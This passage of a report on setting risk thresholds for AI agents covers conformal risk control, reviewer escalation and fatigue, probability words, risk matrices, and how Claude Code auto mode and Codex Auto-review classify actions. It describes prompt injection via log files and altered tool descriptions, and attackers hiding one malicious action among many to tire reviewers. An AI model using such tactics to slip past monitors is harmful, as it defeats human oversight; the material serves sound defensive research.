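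Rahman and colleagues found this problem in realistic tool calls. About 12% of the fields in their data named a target, such as a recipient or a payment account, so a 1% overall limit would permit harm in roughly 8% of those target fields. In one benchmark, a method with a 10% overall limit kept the overall rate to 2.9% but let through every target field that attackers had altered.

Their remedy is a separate limit and threshold for each kind of field. This cut the share of tasks the agents completed from 35% without any defence to 10% if the software rejected suspicious calls, or to 25% if it could restore a trusted value instead. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so the agents had no chance to find another way to finish the task.

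Separate limits also need enough cases of each kind. With n calibration cases of a kind, the lowest limit the rule can support is 1/(n+1). Each calibration set contained at most 22 fields with passwords or other credentials, and the average lowest limit for credentials ranged from 6.7% to 64%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with other sensitive fields, which brings back a smaller version of the original problem.

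Measuring losses in money would help account for severity, but the rule would then need far more data. If the worst possible loss is $50 million and the company has 1,000 past cases, B/(n+1) is about $50,000. No threshold could meet a lower limit on the average loss per action, even if none of the past cases caused any loss. A hard limit is more useful for losses of that size.

### Robots that ask for help

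*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should consult a person. It uses conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control extends. Someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model writes several possible next steps and scores them like answers to a multiple-choice question. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a threshold, which the researchers calibrated on 400 labelled examples. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose.

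The calibration ensures that the options kept include the right one at the rate the user chooses. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on the lowest score in each sequence, so that the error rate applied to the whole task rather than to each step.

In 50 trials of sorting toy food, with a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, so someone had to be available almost every time, even though the target allowed one failure in four.

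The target covers the choice of plan, but not whether the robot can carry it out or how often it needs help. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because it could not always carry out the plan. When the researchers repeated the planning with GPT-3.5, which was worse at the multiple-choice questions, planning success stayed at 87%, but the share of cases that needed help rose from 67% to 86%. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

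Later systems relax some of these assumptions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. Its system adds a "none of the above" option. If only that option is left, the system asks a person to take over the controls, then learns from the correction. In a cup-moving task, the human intervention rate was 6%, compared with 16% under an older method that requests help whenever several copies of the control model give conflicting outputs. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to need help less often.

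*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) applies a stricter test: a run fails if its error rate ever exceeds the limit, even if the final average is acceptable. With a 30% limit on a stream of medical exam questions, the method answered 91% of them and never exceeded the limit in 20 runs. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that decisions with different failure costs need separate calibration, which fits Rahman and colleagues' findings. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) uses KnowNo to show how to limit failures when nothing can verify an individual action, such as a guess about which bowl someone meant.

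### How small risks add up

A low risk per action can still mean a high risk for the whole job. If each of N actions independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Risk per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

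To keep the chance of any harm in 1,000 actions to 1%, the risk per action has to be about 1 in 100,000.

Real actions are seldom independent. Suppose a fault affects one job in a thousand and makes all 1,000 actions in that job harmful. The average risk per action is still 0.1%, but 99.9% of jobs finish without any harm. A company that knows only the risk per action can't tell whether harmful actions are spread across many jobs or concentrated in a few.

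### How much testing a low rate needs

If a company tests n independent actions and sees no harm, the rule of three lets it say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n.

A claim of "below 1 in 10,000" therefore needs about 30,000 test actions without any harm, or about 47,000 in total if one of them causes harm. The 1-in-100,000 rate from the previous example would take about 300,000 clean tests. A thousand clean tests support only a claim of "below 0.3%", and at a rate of 0.3% the next thousand actions would include at least one harm 95% of the time.

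Someone also has to check whether each test action was harmful. At $5 a check, 30,000 checks cost $150,000. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful actions, the company needs 60,000 checks. The result applies only to one version of the agent on one mix of tasks, so the company may have to repeat all the tests and checks for a new model.

Rahman and colleagues had about 91 credential fields across all six models, enough to support a limit of about 3%. They would have needed about 300 to support a limit of 1% with 95% confidence.

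Conformal risk control appears to need less data than the rule of three, since 9,999 error-free cases satisfy its formula for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The requirements differ because conformal risk control limits the average risk over repeated calibrations, whereas the rule of three gives 95% confidence about the particular system tested.

### Limits on running totals

If a company can't show that each action is safe enough, it can limit how much the agent does before someone or something checks. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the AI search company Perplexity with researchers from two universities. In its example of the problem, an agent is allowed to restart a service, and an instruction planted in a log file makes it do so repeatedly. Each restart is within the rules, but together they keep the service offline.

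Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits stated in it, such as who may receive an email, the most the agent may transfer at once or how many messages it may send in total. It also assigns the task to a category. For each category, RATION has a list of permitted tools and limits on three running totals:

- all tool calls
- calls that change data or contact an outside party
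- tokens, the small units of text that the model reads and writes

Each limit is the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks. If the limits fit new tasks equally well, about 5% of ordinary tasks will exceed each one, and between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one.

Ordinary code keeps the three running totals during the task. It blocks any call that breaks a limit from the user's request or uses a tool that isn't on the list. When a call would push a total over its limit, the code holds the call, tells the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half, so a limit of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45. The agent can then propose the action again, so the totals slow down an agent under an attacker's influence but don't reliably stop it. No person took part in the tests, although Du and colleagues expect a deployed version to ask the user.

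They tested RATION against attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. On the other three, attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. Adding the controls one at a time on the benchmark AgentDyn shows how much each contributed:

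| Controls in use | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| And user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| And list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| And running totals from past tasks | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits on totals clearly helped here, especially those that came from the user. The limits from past tasks also stopped some legitimate work, and adding them made no difference to the success of attacks in the telecoms part of DTap. Attackers who tailored their instructions to RATION succeeded there up to 15.7% of the time, mostly by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools. Restoring the original descriptions reduced their success rate to 1.2%.

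RATION doesn't combine its totals into one risk score. None of them measures harm, so nobody can convert "30 calls" into a probability like the 63% above. Each total also covers only one task, so an attacker who spreads a fraud over 50 refund requests would start each request with the totals at zero. The company would need a daily or per-customer total to notice.

### Sending the right cases to the right reviewer

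Chow's rule escalates the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, but a reviewer may be less accurate than the model on those cases. Suppose a model is right on 90% of damage claims and 70% of disputes about account history. A reviewer who can inspect photos of the damage is right on 98% of the claims but 60% of the disputes. A rule based on the model's confidence sends the disputes for review and lowers accuracy on them by 10 percentage points, whereas sending the damage claims instead would raise accuracy on those by 8 points.

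In this second approach, which researchers call learning to defer, the decision to escalate a case depends on how accurate the model and the reviewer are each likely to be on it. To learn where reviewers do better, a company needs their decisions and the true outcomes for the same cases. These must include some cases it would normally automate, or it would never discover that reviewers are good at them.

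When reviewers have little time, the company should also consider how much loss each review prevents. Reviewing a $5,000 refund with a 1% chance of harm saves $25 on average if reviewers catch half of the harmful ones. At the same catch rate, reviewing a $500 refund with a 6% chance of harm saves only $15, despite its higher score. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful small refunds, however, the saving rises to $27 and the small refund should go first.

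*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes two methods that build limits on reviewer capacity into learning to defer. DeCCaF (2024) assigns cases among several reviewers based on how serious each kind of mistake is and how many cases each person can handle. It assumes that a reviewer's error rate stays the same however many cases they see. FALCON (2026) instead uses fatigue curves from psychology to model how a reviewer's accuracy falls as their workload grows.

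### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan combined these ideas in a simulation of a reviewer who oversees a coding agent. The test set has 125 actions, which Turan labelled alone: 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 that the reviewer should block. Most are deliberately difficult, including 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as an encoded command that deletes files. Another 16 look alarming, though 12 are harmless. Fixed rules and a language model, Anthropic's Haiku, give each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the software escalates any action that scores at or above a threshold.

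Turan assigned these costs to each decision:

| Turan's label | Allow automatically | Escalate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties and a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything gives the lowest total penalty. Allowing one action that the reviewer should block adds 49 to the total, while escalating all 42 safe actions adds only 42. Automation therefore lowers the total only if the scores separate safe actions from the worst ones almost perfectly, and they didn't. At the Neyman-Pearson point for zero misses, the software had to escalate nearly every safe action. A stronger model, Anthropic's Sonnet, could safely allow only a few of them.

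The simulation then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires. After ℓ reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one. By the 45th review the catch rate is 60%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%. Dangerous actions, meaning those that need approval or blocking, can now get through in two ways: the software allows them, or the reviewer is too tired to notice.

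| Reviewer capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse than the best policy at every capacity, but even the best policy sends reviewers far more actions than they can handle comfortably. At a capacity of 25, it sends them 80 of the 125 actions, because the scores are so poor that a tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than no review. More capacity helps more than a better threshold. At a capacity of 25, escalating the best share of actions instead of all of them reduces the share of dangerous actions let through by 15 percentage points, and doubling the capacity reduces it by a further 20.

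An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If the policy escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. This assumes that the malicious action scores high enough to reach the reviewer.

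Turan assumed reviewers' fatigue rather than measuring it, so the model can't show that full escalation is worse with real people. The formula lowers reviewers' accuracy after a set number of reviews, gives them no breaks and makes them perfect when fresh. Later experiments with people measure how their performance changes. All of Turan's results come from the same 125 actions, and Turan presents them as a demonstration of a measuring tool, not as estimates for real workplaces.

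The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model label the actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement between the three roles, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role. Turan gave the roles different attitudes to risk, so some of the disagreement was built in. Because a model played all three roles, the result doesn't show how often human reviewers would disagree.

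If reviewers tire in this way, the error limits at the start of this section become harder to guarantee. Conformal risk control requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. This holds if the company counts only harmful actions that the software allows, but not if it also counts those that a tired reviewer approves, because extra reviews can then let more harm through. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the requirement fails, the true risk can come close to the worst possible loss, whatever limit the company chose.

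They suggest repairing this by assigning each setting the worst loss found at that setting or any more cautious one. In Turan's model with a capacity of 25, the most cautious setting escalates everything and lets 57% of dangerous actions through. The repaired rule could therefore never certify a limit below 57%, even though 42% is achievable.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses that can rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The paper mainly uses it to limit how far a new version of an agent may depart from a trusted older one, given the risk a user will accept. But its rule also requires every more cautious setting to meet the limit, so the rule would fail here for the same reason.

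A company can avoid the problem by having its most cautious setting cap reviews at the number its staff can handle and refuse or postpone everything else above the threshold. Tightening the threshold would then no longer overload the staff, but more customers with legitimate requests would have to wait or go without.

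## Judgement studies: how people turn views about risk into numbers and rules

The thresholds in the last two sections depend on figures that people have to supply, such as how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Few people have ever stated such a figure. They are more likely to call a loss "unlikely" or a risk "high", and someone then has to turn those words into a rule that software can apply.

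### Probability words

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked what odds they had in mind. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering 65%, which startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

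Kent and a colleague responded with a table of fixed meanings. Their first version attached odds to 11 phrases, but they dropped it because intelligence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. The second had five bands between certainty and impossibility. "Probable", for example, meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, which is close to the severe uncertainty that Zanotti and colleagues describe.

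Some colleagues objected that Kent's definitions gave language a false precision, others laughed, and he gave up on printing the table in every estimate. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed what people meant by such phrases and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on the others.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, adopted fixed meanings for words about probability. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%, according to a list by Verma, Howgego and Padma for the news site SciDev.Net. Many readers understand the words differently. Mother Jones reported in *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) that members of the public put "very unlikely" at 41% on average.

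That article drew on work by the psychologist David Budescu. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, tested the IPCC's phrases on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Only 27% of people read the phrases as the IPCC intends, and supplying the numbers raised the share to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Most people overestimated the low probabilities and underestimated the high ones. An earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* by Budescu, Broomell and Por, also found that readers departed from the IPCC's definitions even when they could consult them.

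Budescu (2016) proposed tying each phrase to a range of numbers that authors could narrow when the evidence allowed. For "likely", for example, they could narrow 60–85% to 65–75%. With the range printed beside the phrase, readers would not need a separate guide. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) points out that people often ignore such guides.

People also tend to assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the event it describes is very bad. A company that multiplies these probabilities by the size of the loss would count the severity twice.

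Ordinary words are also too coarse for the range where review thresholds often lie. In the refund example, review began at a 0.2% chance of harm, or 0.02% if the loss was ten times as large. Kent's lowest band starts at 2%, and the IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. On either scale, an instruction to escalate refunds that are "likely" to be improper would let through one with a 50% chance of fraud.

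### How language models read the same words

An agent told to "escalate if harm is possible" has to interpret "possible" too. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models from six companies to turn 11 probability words into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and gave numbers close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other words tended to be higher than people's.

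Models and people differed most on "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The human average obscures a split between people who read the word as close to zero and others who read it as close to 50%. Kent used the word to signal that nobody knows the odds, so a model that reads it as 51% treats unknown odds as roughly even.

When the researchers also asked for an explanation, each model's answers became more consistent, but the models differed more from one another. A company that switches models could therefore change which cases go to review, even if its policy stays the same.

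Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. Most models gave a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. The paper cites earlier work in which models gave the same word a higher number when they believed the statement it was attached to, and this effect was much larger than in people. If an agent already suspects fraud, it may read a colleague's "unlikely" as a higher risk than the colleague meant.

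In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) found that language models struggled with words that express probability, such as "likely", unless researchers trained them for the purpose. Models have improved since, but a company can still avoid the problem by using numbers for both the score and the threshold.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with the likelihood of an event on one axis and its severity on the other. Each cell has a grade and often a colour. Ratings of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, like those OpenAI recommends, also sort risks into a few broad grades. A very simple matrix might divide likelihood at 10% and losses at $10,000:

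| | Loss up to $10,000 | Loss above $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance above 10% | Medium | High |
| Chance up to 10% | Low | Medium |

An 11% chance of losing $11,000 falls in the "high" cell, while a 9% chance of losing $90,000 is only "medium", even though its expected loss is nearly seven times as large ($8,100 compared with $1,210). A company that reviewed only "high" risks would not review the one with the larger expected loss.

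*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that such reversals are a mathematical property of these grids. They are most common when more likely events tend to be less severe, as in the example above. If most of a company's risks followed that pattern, the matrix could rank them less accurately than a coin toss would. An AI agent's errors may well follow this pattern, with many small overpayments and very few deleted databases.

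Cox also finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. One reason is that very different risks get the same grade. In the matrix above, a 90% chance of losing $5 million and the 11% chance of losing $11,000 are both "high", although the expected loss from the first is more than 3,000 times as large.

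Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and multiplying them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each level is five times the one below it, as on many real scales, so the levels stand for 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, and one with likelihood 2 and impact 3 scores 6. But multiplying the underlying values gives 625 and 125, so the risk with the lower score is five times as large.

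Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who defends risk matrices, concedes that they can produce misleading ratings, but writes that they promote a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which problems to treat first. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but acknowledges that they are popular when there is little or no data.

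These are fair points about meetings, where someone can notice that the $90,000 risk is in the wrong cell. Software applies the grades to thousands of actions without any such discussion. A company could still use a matrix to list and debate its risks, then set the agent's thresholds from probabilities and losses.

### Labels, colours and dread

How a risk matrix presents its levels affects how well people use it. For *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised experiments in which 2,699 people in the UK answered questions about flood risks. In the first, people given a standard matrix scored 7.6 out of 18 on questions comparing risks, and people given a short paragraph of text scored 7.2, a difference that chance could explain.

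The second experiment compared two ways of numbering the levels. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the previous one. People who saw the labels 1 to 5 scored 7.6 on average, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.4. The grid seems to have mattered less than the labels, since people who saw a text description with the larger numbers and a separate key scored 10.9. Even with the larger numbers, people got many of the comparisons wrong.

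Colour can also affect decisions. Researchers at Cambridge University's Winton Centre found that people prefer changes that move a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people show this bias most. A manager choosing between two controls might therefore pick the one that moves a risk from red to amber, even if the other would prevent more harm.

People also disagree about the ratings themselves. Cox notes that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge what counts as "severe". Time to reflect does not reliably resolve the disagreement, because it comes partly from people's beliefs and worldviews. In surveys published in the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that lay people's ratings of a hazard follow how much they dread it, while experts' ratings follow expected deaths more closely.

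Dread can reasonably affect how bad someone considers a harm, though it may be a poor guide to how likely that harm is. A hospital manager might consider one leaked psychiatric record worse than a hundred billing errors that cost the same in total. A single "risk" rating mixes likelihood and severity. If the manager rates them separately, dread can count towards the severity of the leak without distorting the estimate of its likelihood.

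### Thresholds that doctors state and thresholds they use

Medicine has the most direct evidence on whether people's thresholds match the harms and benefits of their decisions. Researchers can ask doctors how probable a disease must be before they would treat it, calculate a threshold from the harms and benefits of treatment, or infer one from doctors' decisions about individual patients.

For tuberculosis, doctors' stated thresholds of 20% to 50% are far above the calculated 2% to 3% mentioned in the theory section. de Rooij and colleagues examine where the gap comes from. In Rwanda, 28 health professionals gave an average threshold of 52.5%. When researchers put the professionals' own estimates of the harms into the formula, the result was 2.8%, almost the same as with estimates from published research. The professionals seem to have known the harms but combined them differently from the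 formula.

One possible reason is that clinicians consider a death caused by needless treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. Including cost and regret in the Rwandan calculation raised the threshold to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%. In a larger study of 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, including them lowered the calculated threshold slightly, from 2.9% to 2.0%, so regret can't be the whole explanation. It remains unclear whether the formula leaves out a belief that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, or whether clinicians combine the numbers badly and set a threshold that leads to avoidable deaths.

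To infer a threshold from decisions, researchers show doctors many invented patients with different probabilities of disease. They then find the probability at which half of the decisions are to treat. De Rooij and colleagues report the results of one such study, of patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis:

| Patient | Doctors treat above |
|---|---:|
| In hospital, stable | 80% |
| Outpatient, stable | 75% |
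| Outpatient, unstable | 29% |
| In hospital, unstable | 3.4% |
| Possible tuberculous meningitis, unstable | about 0% |

The theory predicts this direction, because withholding treatment does more harm to a sicker patient. The spread also shows that a single stated range of "20% to 50%" is a poor guide to what doctors do. A company that asked its refund staff for one threshold could get an equally uninformative average across small refunds, large refunds and suspected account theft.

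*How do physicians decide to treat* gave 41 physicians cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia and also found that they responded in the right direction, with fewer treating when the benefits were small relative to the harms. A model based on regret matched the recommended treatments slightly better than one based on expected outcomes. According to *The threshold model revisited*, clinicians seldom use the threshold model at the bedside, even though charts that make it easier to use have existed for more than two decades.

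### Berk's cost ratio for murder forecasts

In 2005, Philadelphia's probation and parole department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of its probationers and parolees would commit murder. The department wanted to decide who should get closer supervision and more services, since each officer typically supervised 150 to 200 people. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers obtained the costs of forecasting errors.

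In several conversations with the researchers, department officials said they thought missing a future murderer was a very serious error. Wrongly flagging someone did not especially trouble them, because the extra services might be a good idea anyway. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", they broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Among the 30,000 people whose records the researchers used to build the forecasts, 322 faced a charge of murder or attempted murder within two years. The table compares a standard statistical method, which treated both errors as equally bad, with a machine-learning method set to the officials' ratio:

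| Forecast | People flagged | Flagged and later charged | Charged but missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard method, equal costs | 2 | 1 | 321 |
| Machine learning, 10:1 | 1,901 | 137 | 185 |

The ratio does not explain the whole difference, because the method changed too. Seed (2009), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, objects that the standard method would also have flagged more people at a lower threshold. With a ratio of 10:1, the threshold should be 1/11, or 9.1%, but the standard method used 50%.

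Seed's more serious objection is that the researchers applied the ratio to the wrong quantity. They adjusted the model until it produced about ten false alarms for every miss. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the department should flag each person whose risk is above 9.1%, however many errors of each kind result. In the separate test data, the model flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 (6.3%) later faced charges.

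The forecasts did badly by the officials' own standard. In the test data there were 2,193 false alarms and 198 misses. If each miss counts as ten false alarms, these errors are equivalent to 4,173 false alarms. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 people who were charged, which is equivalent to 3,450. Seed estimates that the forecasts match flagging nobody only if each miss counts as about 15 false alarms. That calculation assumes that flagging someone always prevents the crime. If closer supervision prevented half of these crimes, each miss would have to count as about 30 false alarms.

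The forecasts might still have been worth using, because the officials' ratio may have been too low. In Philadelphia a false alarm meant closer supervision, not the needless imprisonment Seed assumed. If supervision did little harm, a murder would be far more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. The officials had described false alarms as almost harmless, then given a ratio that made ten of them as bad as one murder or attempted murder. People who supply such a ratio need to see what a false alarm involves and what the ratio implies before anyone builds a model on it.

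Others may also prefer a different ratio. In a survey experiment, Americans who chose such ratios accepted more false alarms than misses, but fewer false alarms per miss than existing risk tools allow.

### When the person has no settled number

The Philadelphia officials gave a number only when pressed, and such a number may change with the method of asking. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tested two methods on postgraduate students with healthcare experience. One question was how likely drug-resistant tuberculosis must be before a patient should get a longer and potentially more toxic treatment.

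For the first method, each group listed the harms of treating needlessly and of failing to treat. The students rated and discussed the harms, and then each divided 100 points among them. The threshold is the share of points that goes to the harms of needless treatment. For example, if the students gave those harms 50 points, they would treat patients whose chance of resistant disease was above 50%. This is the two-way formula from the theory section, with points in place of money.

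The four groups arrived at thresholds between 50% and 53%, but one had started at 61% and reached 52% only after repeating the last step. When students instead decided whether to treat individual invented patients, the thresholds inferred from their choices were about 36%. They needed less proof to treat a particular patient than their own weighing of the harms implied.

Worked cases seem to give repeatable answers, since the two sets of students who used them gave thresholds within a percentage point of each other, but that doesn't make 36% the right threshold. The gap between the two methods is a reason to use both and ask people to explain the difference. If a refund manager assigns costs that imply a 2% threshold, but refuses only cases above 20% when shown examples, the manager has probably left out a cost or misjudged one.

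Another option is the threshold technique, which Hauber reviews. A patient compares two treatments while an interviewer changes one feature until the patient switches. An interviewer could similarly ask the refund manager whether preventing one improper refund is worth 100 needless reviews, then 500, then 2,000. If the manager's answer changes at about 1,200 reviews, and each review costs $5, the implied harm of an improper refund is about $6,000. Hauber concludes that the technique may be viable for informing regulators, but that researchers still need to learn how well its results predict patients' choices.

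The people in these studies mostly set thresholds for work they knew. Someone who has just installed an agent has less experience to draw on. Users who choose "ask" for most of their standing rules may be postponing the decision until they see a real case.

### When the number does not fit new cases

A clear threshold can be right in one setting and wrong in another. In a US study, doctors who had a rapid influenza test in the office ordered a test once the probability of influenza exceeded about 5%. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* found a higher threshold for testing in remote consultations, where getting more information meant arranging a visit in person. The threshold for treating hardly changed.

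The doctors behaved as the theory recommends, because gathering more information had become more costly. In the refund example, raising the cost of a review from $5 to $20 would raise the review threshold from 0.2% to 0.8%. A company that had stored the costs and the catch rate could recalculate the threshold, but one that had stored only the 0.2% figure would have to question its staff again.

Recalculating a threshold works only if the formula still includes the right harms. Jacobs and colleagues argue that people need to estimate thresholds separately for each local setting and again when conditions change. For an agent, that might mean setting a new threshold when it gains a tool or starts serving another country. Worked cases can help if they include awkward combinations, such as a small refund to a recently changed account. In the tuberculosis study, the researchers could see that the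 patient's condition moved the threshold from about 80% to almost zero because they had varied the condition as well as the probability.

### When several people hold different numbers

Averaging can hide a disagreement without settling it. If Kent's colleagues had averaged their odds, they might have got around 50%, and the State Department would not have learned from that figure that some of them expected an attack and others did not.

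The easiest way to handle a disagreement is to test whether it changes any decisions. Berk and colleagues tried ratios from 7:1 to 12:1 and found that the results did not change enough for anyone involved to raise concerns, so officials who disagreed within that range had little reason to keep arguing. In the invented table of 1,000 refunds, any threshold above 10% and up to 50% selects the same 30 refunds. Managers who favour 20% and 45% would therefore review the same refunds, but one who favours 80% would review none. If a disagreement does change decisions, the company can allow actions that everyone would allow, refuse those that everyone would refuse and send the rest to a person.

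Deliberation can bring members of a group closer together, but different groups may still reach different conclusions. Jacobs and colleagues had two groups consider when to switch HIV patients to a second, more expensive treatment in a poor country. One group chose a threshold of 24%. The other chose 46%, then 42% after repeating the last step. Both groups had discussed the harms at length, so the outcome may have depended on who took part. A regulator can end such a disagreement by fixing a number, but then has to decide what that number should be.

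All of Jacobs's participants considered their group's results acceptable. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they were students in the researchers' own classes and nobody tested whether the thresholds led to better treatment. No patients took part, and the researchers recommend including them in future work. A similar study for a refund agent would include customers.

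## Benchmarks: how well AI systems classify and score risk

A risk threshold works only if a model can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Benchmarks test how well models do this, and two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have detailed public results. Both run commands on a user's computer and can have a second model review risky actions, a feature Anthropic calls auto mode and OpenAI calls Auto-review.

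### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches, including some on a server shared with colleagues, and writes a command to delete every branch whose name matches a pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens before such a command runs.

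Ordinary software first applies the user's standing rules and an allowlist of read-only tools. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review, since programmers can inspect and reverse them. Everything else goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

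The classifier first does a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this check. If an action is flagged, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. A list of exceptions allows harmless actions that match a rule, such as installing software that the project already lists. The classifier then checks what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't cover a mass deletion on the shared server.

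Users can add block rules, exceptions and services they trust. By August 2026, auto mode also had "hard denies". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. But a model still classifies each action, so a hard deny is weaker than an enforced limit.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the tools' output, the classifier did worse at detecting overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

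After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

### How Auto-review differs

Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a review begins only when the agent asks to exceed those limits, for example to edit a file outside the sandbox or contact a blocked website, so the reviewer never examines a harmful deletion that the sandbox already permits.

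For each request, the Codex CLI reviewer grades the risk as low, medium, high or critical. It also grades how far the user authorised the action, as unknown, low, medium or high (*Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, 2026). Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, and the reviewer always refuses critical ones (*Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, 2026). A high-risk action needs enough authorisation from the user, so deleting a database might pass if the user named that database, but not if the agent picked it.

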